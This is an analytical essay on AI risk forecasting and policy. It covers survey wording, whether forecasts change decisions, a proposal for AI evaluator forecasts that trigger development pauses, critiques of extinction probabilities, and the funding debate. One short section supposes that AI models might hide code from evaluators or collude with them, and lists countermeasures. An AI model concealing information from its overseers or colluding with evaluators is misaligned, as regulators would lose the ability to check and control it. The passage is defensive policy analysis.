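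FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't establish what the respondents meant. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster said he had misread it. If others did too, the 23% combines answers to different questions.

FRI chose the wording so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that the wording helps separate a stubborn expert's own view from his expectation of what his peers will say. He added that the report's main findings had other support, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate them. But the error did affect one of the few questions about AI progress in general, and FRI had cited the result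 twice in its introductory post.

In titotal's view, FRI should have asked the expert how likely she thought each scenario was, and then either how likely each was to be the panel's most common choice or what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. FRI couldn't score the first answer, but it is the one most readers want. Either of the others would show how much she trusts the panel.

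Studies that use reciprocal scoring should state which question the forecasters answered. "Superforecasters think the law would halve the risk" and "superforecasters expect other superforecasters to say that the law would halve the risk" are different findings, and a minister who reads the first should be able to assume that the study asked forecasters for their own views. Organisers who collect both answers can publish both. A large gap between them would show that many of the forecasters think their peers are wrong.

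## What policymakers do with the results, and how far they should rely on them

A minister can read a clear and correctly described forecast and still do what she had already planned. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore judges forecasts by whether they directly affect important decisions. To show that a forecast did this, somebody has to name a decision and explain how it would have been different without the forecast. Sending the minister a memo or citing the forecast in a report she reads makes an effect more likely, but doesn't show that there was one.

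### Where the forecasts went

FRI condensed its survey on biological risk into a short briefing memo. Williams and colleagues open it with the main findings and use charts to show how AI capabilities and safeguards would change the risk. An official could learn in ten minutes which safeguards the experts thought would help. The memo is evidence that FRI delivered its findings, but not that policymakers used them.

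Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, gave a broader account of its influence in April 2026, in a reply under *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (Abramovitch, 2026). He mentioned presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office and to American and British government bodies that deal with AI, and citations in the International AI Safety Report and in reports by RAND. He didn't name a law or regulation that changed because of FRI's work. The citations show that people who write for governments find the forecasts worth repeating, but officials may read them without changing their decisions.

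Some groups don't try to reach officials directly. One described in *Powerful Predictions* prefers to share its research with AI policy specialists in think tanks, companies and government. This may work well, but it makes influence hard to trace, because an adviser can pass on a conclusion without mentioning its source.

#### Government platforms

Other programmes have involved officials from the start. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, launched Foretell, a public forecasting site on technology and security. Its staff broke broad scenarios that interested policymakers into short-range questions with measurable answers. The project later moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and then to RAND, which calls it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The British government has an internal platform, Cosmic Bazaar, where officials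 from many departments forecast international events.

There appears to be no public account of a specific decision that changed because of INFER or Metaculus. A commenter under *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* found the two platforms' visible impact per dollar underwhelming and doubted that private influence made up for it. Another commenter, in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, is more positive and says that British ministerial teams, American officials, AI companies and large philanthropic funds have used forecasting to inform decisions. This commenter counts use of either the forecasting process or its results, so the examples might include a team that discussed a forecast and kept its original plan.

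Robin Hanson argued in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that companies and governments spend huge amounts on forecasts, but most spend little or nothing on checking whether they are accurate. The founder of a company that has sold forecasting software to more than 150 organisations said in the 2026 debate that clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the predictions were inaccurate. The founder said managers sometimes ignored the results because using them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder has a reason to blame the customers, but if this account is right, more accurate forecasts wouldn't have helped.

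#### AI companies

*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* mentions that DeepMind hired forecasters from the Swift Centre and that OpenAI hired forecasters for its work on GPT-4. OpenAI asked its forecasters how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's release might speed up competition between AI developers. They expected that delaying the release by another six months and publicizing it less would slow that competition. The forecasts compared options that OpenAI had, and they reached the people who could choose between them. OpenAI published the forecasts with the model in March 2023 but didn't explain whether they had affected the release.

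Rosenberg wrote that FRI's work had informed AI companies' policies on how to scale up their models safely, but that confidentiality prevented him from giving most of the details. Such confidentiality is normal when advising a company, but it means outsiders can't check the claim or tell whether the advice helped. If the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk are wrong, a company that relied on them may have adopted weaker safeguards than it would have chosen on its own.

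#### Funders

The best-documented decision is that of Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better AI tests. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Their forecasts also suggested that progress on those tests had little to do with the disagreement about AI's effects. According to Rosenberg, FRI heard that these findings had helped prompt the foundation's public invitation, which cites the tournament.

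Research on cruxes should be used this way. A funder learned that the answers people were collecting wouldn't settle much, and paid for better questions. But the testimony is second-hand. The foundation also funds FRI and was already interested in AI risk, so it might have paid for better tests anyway.

### Forecasts that trigger rules

If officials tend to ignore forecasts, a government could write forecasts into its rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already does this to a small extent. Companies that sign it estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and may take outside forecasts and surveys into account. But the estimate doesn't restrict what a company can do.

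Abaluck proposes a much stronger rule. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems from leading AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately estimate the chance of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if a developer continued as planned. If the estimates crossed a threshold, the developer would have to pause work on more advanced models while people audited it. Work could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

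Most existing proposals for conditional rules depend on what a model can already do. For example, a developer would have to add safeguards if a test showed that its model can help someone make a weapon. Abaluck worries that such a test may come too late or measure the wrong ability. A forecast can give earlier warning, but it's harder to check than a test, which another laboratory can repeat, because the twelve months it covers happen only once.

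The rule also prevents anyone from checking its most important forecasts. If the evaluators forecast a 12% chance of disaster and the government stops the work, nobody will learn whether 12% was reasonable. Forecasts above the threshold could therefore be far too high without anyone finding out. Abaluck would instead test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, security incidents and the scores of unreleased models. One example is how much a model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small network about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled person.

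AI forecasters would probably not pass such a test yet. In Abaluck's analysis, the best models are about as accurate as the median forecast from the public, and less accurate than superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, likewise found that professional forecasters did much better than individual AI systems as of May 2026. Those comparisons used public information, but access to a developer's private files might give AI evaluators a large advantage. Abaluck wants to measure that advantage before any government relies on AI evaluators, and to use superforecasters alongside them until then.

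#### Manipulation

A developer facing a pause has a strong reason to hide information. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train models and, in serious cases, criminal charges. These penalties may deter a company from deleting files, but researchers could stop writing down worries that would raise the forecast. Both the evaluators and the company's own safety staff would then know less.

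AI models might also hide code from the evaluators or make deals with them. Abaluck's precautions include using models from different sources, keeping their identities secret from the developers, and responding harshly to any communication between a model and an evaluator. He doesn't expect them to prevent all evasion, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests he is right to worry.

Another weak point is his plan to feed the prices of public prediction markets into the forecasts. Commenters under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the LessWrong copy of Abramovitch's post, mention death threats against a journalist whose report on a missile attack affected bets. They also mention an investigation into whether someone had tampered with an airport thermometer that settled a bet. If a price could also help stop a competitor's research, people would have a reason to manipulate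 it even if they lost money on the bet.

#### Access and explanation

Developers would not want a rival's model to read their code, so Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outgoing network connection. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave. This would protect trade secrets but make the decision hard to challenge. A company might have to stop work worth billions of dollars because of a probability whose explanation the public can't read. The facilities would also be an attractive target for spies because they would hold every leading developer's secrets.

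#### Who chooses the forecasters

Whether a forecast crosses a risk threshold can depend on who the forecasters are. If a rule required action above a 1% risk, the choice between the worried and sceptical groups in FRI's adversarial collaboration would determine whether the government had to act. A government that didn't want to restrict AI could appoint sceptics, and its successor could replace them.

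Selecting forecasters by their record would limit this kind of favouritism, but both worried and sceptical forecasters could qualify, because the two groups were similarly accurate in the 2022 tournament. Using AI models instead of people adds another problem, because the companies being regulated build most of the best models.

Abaluck leaves the threshold for action to later work, though he says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly meet it. He also suggests that the headline figure could be the highest of several risks. This would make false alarms common. If a dashboard tracks ten risks, and each forecast has an independent 5% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold in a given month, at least one will do so in about 40% of months. It seems better to let a forecast trigger an audit, and to require a pause only if the auditors find a problem. A false alarm would then take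 up a few weeks of inspectors' time.

### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all. They don't object to researchers forecasting extinction or to companies using the results. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to those affected, such as developers who could no longer release open models, and that nobody can justify these probabilities.

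An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters estimating the risk of human extinction from AI have instead tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by combining a count of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and government will develop.

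That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the same kind of speculation that other people offer. A forecaster's record on elections wouldn't convince anyone to believe her if she predicted that aliens would land within a year.

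#### Can a record reveal exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that a forecaster's track record could not show that they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they calculate that each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score.

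This number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. About 100,000 questions would be enough if both answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%. Organisers can therefore detect whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events in general, though it takes many questions. But nobody has 1,000 independent events that resemble extinction from AI, so the objection still holds for the risk that Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

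They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and because forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes low estimates so severely that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of her range. In a footnote to their essay they say, more accurately, that she should report the average. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, her best answer is about 2.8%. That figure doesn't exaggerate her view, but it depends almost entirely on whether 10% belongs on her list.

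If governments must use one group's forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that they use the superforecasters', because past research has often found generalists more accurate than specialists. The tournament's resolved questions don't support this preference.

#### What they would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also support forecasts of nearer-term, more measurable outcomes, such as AI's effect on jobs, as long as the question measures something important. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that standard too weak to matter much for policy.

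One reader objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader thought policies should also be worthwhile if the risk turns out to be high. Another reader asked what forecasters assume about safety work when they give their probabilities. A forecast of an asteroid impact can leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, but it is less clear what AI development without precautions would look like, because companies try to make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

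### Separating ignorance from chance

Even a well-considered probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die in the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

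Lohn uses the terms Belief and Plausibility from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here one sixth. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against the claim, here four sixths. The difference between them is ignorance. An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to 100%: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of a catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

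| View | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed, 25% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant, 25% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |
| Possible worried view | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |
| Possible sceptical view | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The last two rows show how FRI's worried and sceptical groups could give probabilities 250 times apart while agreeing about the evidence for a catastrophe. They would differ over the evidence against it and over how much they don't know, which is why the worried view has a Plausibility of 99.85%. Nobody asked the groups these questions, so this is only a possibility. Lohn thinks their actual arguments suggest that their levels of Belief differ too.

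The conversion between the three numbers and a probability is less reliable than it seems. If each unseen side of the die is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the chance of a star is 5 in 12 rather than 1 in 3. By the same reasoning, the mostly ignorant expert's probability would be about 50% rather than 25%.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they count the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against a catastrophe, a common method gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of about 4%. Another method, which treats disagreement as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts count the remainder as ignorance from the start, Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. Lohn acknowledges that such different results from different methods are an important shortcoming, and that experts would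 still be trying to quantify something they can't know.

A minister also needs a rule for acting on the answer. Her earlier policy, which costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a $100 billion disaster, is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. With a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, she would reject the policy if she used the Belief and adopt it if she used the Plausibility. Lohn's recommendation is more modest and easier to accept. Officials should keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

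Conditional forecasts, in which experts say which events would change their probabilities and by how much, can help show whether a forecast of 25% reflects ignorance or a good understanding of the process. An expert who knows little should expect to change her forecast more as she learns than one who already understands the process well.

### Deciding without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments' decisions imply probabilities even when they refuse to write them down. If the minister accepts the figures for her policy's cost and benefit but rejects the policy as too expensive, she is acting as though the risk were below 2%. Coefficient Giving notes that "probably" can mean 60% to one person and 90% to another, and that people can't learn from predictions they never stated clearly.

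This is a good reason to write estimates down, but it doesn't make a survey's estimate more accurate than the minister's. She may also have reasons that don't imply any probability, for example that a government shouldn't ban something on evidence it can't explain to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help at any level of risk works well for cheap measures such as better reporting of accidents. It doesn't help with expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high, which are the ones where people argue about how high the risk is.

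Officials can also misread a stated probability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. That is well above the median expert's estimate in the 2022 tournament. An official who is unused to small probabilities might do better with a comparison, for example with other risks that her department already pays to reduce.

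### Are relative answers safer?

Forecasters may be right about relative changes even if they are wrong about the level of risk. Someone who overestimates the risk of extinction tenfold could still be right that a law would halve it. The survey after the 2022 tournament provides some evidence for this. The two groups started with very different estimates, but supposing that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised both by similar factors. However, the groups in the conditional trees study disagreed about whether the absence of aligned AGI by 2070 should raise or lower the estimated risk, perhaps because of the question's wording.

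A ratio is enough to choose between two laws that cost the same and address the same risk, but deciding whether either is worth adopting also requires knowing the level of risk. If the minister's policy halves the risk, it saves $1.5 billion on average when the risk is 3%, but only $190 million when the risk is 0.38%. If the policy costs $1 billion, it saves more than it costs only at the higher risk. The ratio can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the level, as when a law appears to double a risk because governments pass it after accidents.

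Rankings of indicator questions are less reliable, because the value of information (VOI) depends on the absolute probabilities forecasters give. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and considers two events. One has a 0.5% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 10%. The other has a 40% chance and would double her estimate to 0.2%.

| Starting estimate | Share of maximum VOI, rare event | Share of maximum VOI, common event |
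|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 4% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 6% |

If her starting estimate should have been 1% and her other answers are right, the order reverses. The rare event would raise her estimate only tenfold instead of a hundredfold, so learning about it would be worth much less.

The order wouldn't change if her error had multiplied all her extinction estimates by the same factor, because the relative risks would stay the same. But she would then have to be certain of extinction after the rare event, instead of 10% confident. People who imagine a disaster and then estimate the chance of extinction probably don't make errors that multiply every estimate by the same factor. Researchers could publish each ranking for several starting estimates, so that readers can see which questions stay near the top.

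### Has the research repaid its funding?

Abramovitch's post of April 2026 started a public argument about whether forecasting had been worth the money. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, so he had some reason to want forecasting to seem important. He estimated that funders associated with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on it. He saw no clear improvement in any decision they cared about, whereas he could point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He thought forecasting had become part of the movement's culture, an enjoyable game that made people feel productive.

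*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded appropriately* (2026) replied that Coefficient Giving had spent only about $50 million over almost a decade. That is little more than $5 million a year, not the $10 million the post gives. Spending was higher recently, and one commenter counted $15.9 million from the foundation's Forecasting Fund in 2025 alone. Abramovitch's total differs from the post's partly because it includes other funders.

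The reply agrees that spending tens of millions more would probably bring a poor return, but it defends the early grants to platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. It points out that tens of thousands of people consult them every day and that anyone can ask a new question for free. It compares the grants to funding Wikipedia instead of paying a team to write an encyclopedia. Abramovitch had argued that if forecasts were really useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions. The number of visitors doesn't show whether the forecasts are useful, because many visitors may only be curious.

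#### The evidence of use

A commenter on LessWrong gave one of the few concrete examples of forecasts informing a decision. He had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set, in advance, a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. He had also built a website to text subscribers if the markets' probability of a nuclear launch rose above 90%. Abramovitch said the example didn't change his mind. Another commenter pointed out that such markets may understate the danger, because people who bet on a catastrophe that ends the world can't expect to collect their winnings.

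Rosenberg shared many of Abramovitch's concerns but was more optimistic about the results so far. He thought forecasting should be compared with think tanks and data publishers, whose influence is also hard to measure. He also thought a small share of the billions being spent on AI policy should fund better evidence. He conceded that researchers had struggled to find forecasters who are accurate about AI and to fit policy forecasts to what decision-makers need, and he was unsure whether the work would have enough impact in future. Abramovitch replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate its usefulness.

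FRI has shown its confidential examples to its funders and let them judge how valuable the examples are. That is better than no check, but the funders have also put their own money into forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, for example, announces a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts. An independent reviewer reading the same files under a confidentiality agreement would be more convincing.

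The foundation's own choices are inconclusive. It closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, about a month before Abramovitch's post, but it still makes forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which had a January 2026 deadline, had offered $100,000 to $1 million for AI systems that make forecasts more accurate or relevant. Forecasting projects may now have to compete for grants with other ways of reducing AI risk, a comparison Rosenberg accepted as reasonable.

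#### A test of usefulness

Nobody has measured how much forecasts improve the way money is used. An improvement of just 1% in the use of $10 billion would repay the $100 million that Abramovitch estimated, but he distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large number.

A commenter who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested that an organisation could start by recording which parts of its budget are informed by forecasts, and then estimate how much the forecasts change those decisions. She knew of no randomised trials on this question but was working on one. A foundation could run its own trial by asking staff for a provisional decision on each grant, showing forecasts to a randomly chosen half of the staff, and comparing how often each group changed its decisions. It would then have to follow the grants for a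 few years to learn whether the changes were improvements.
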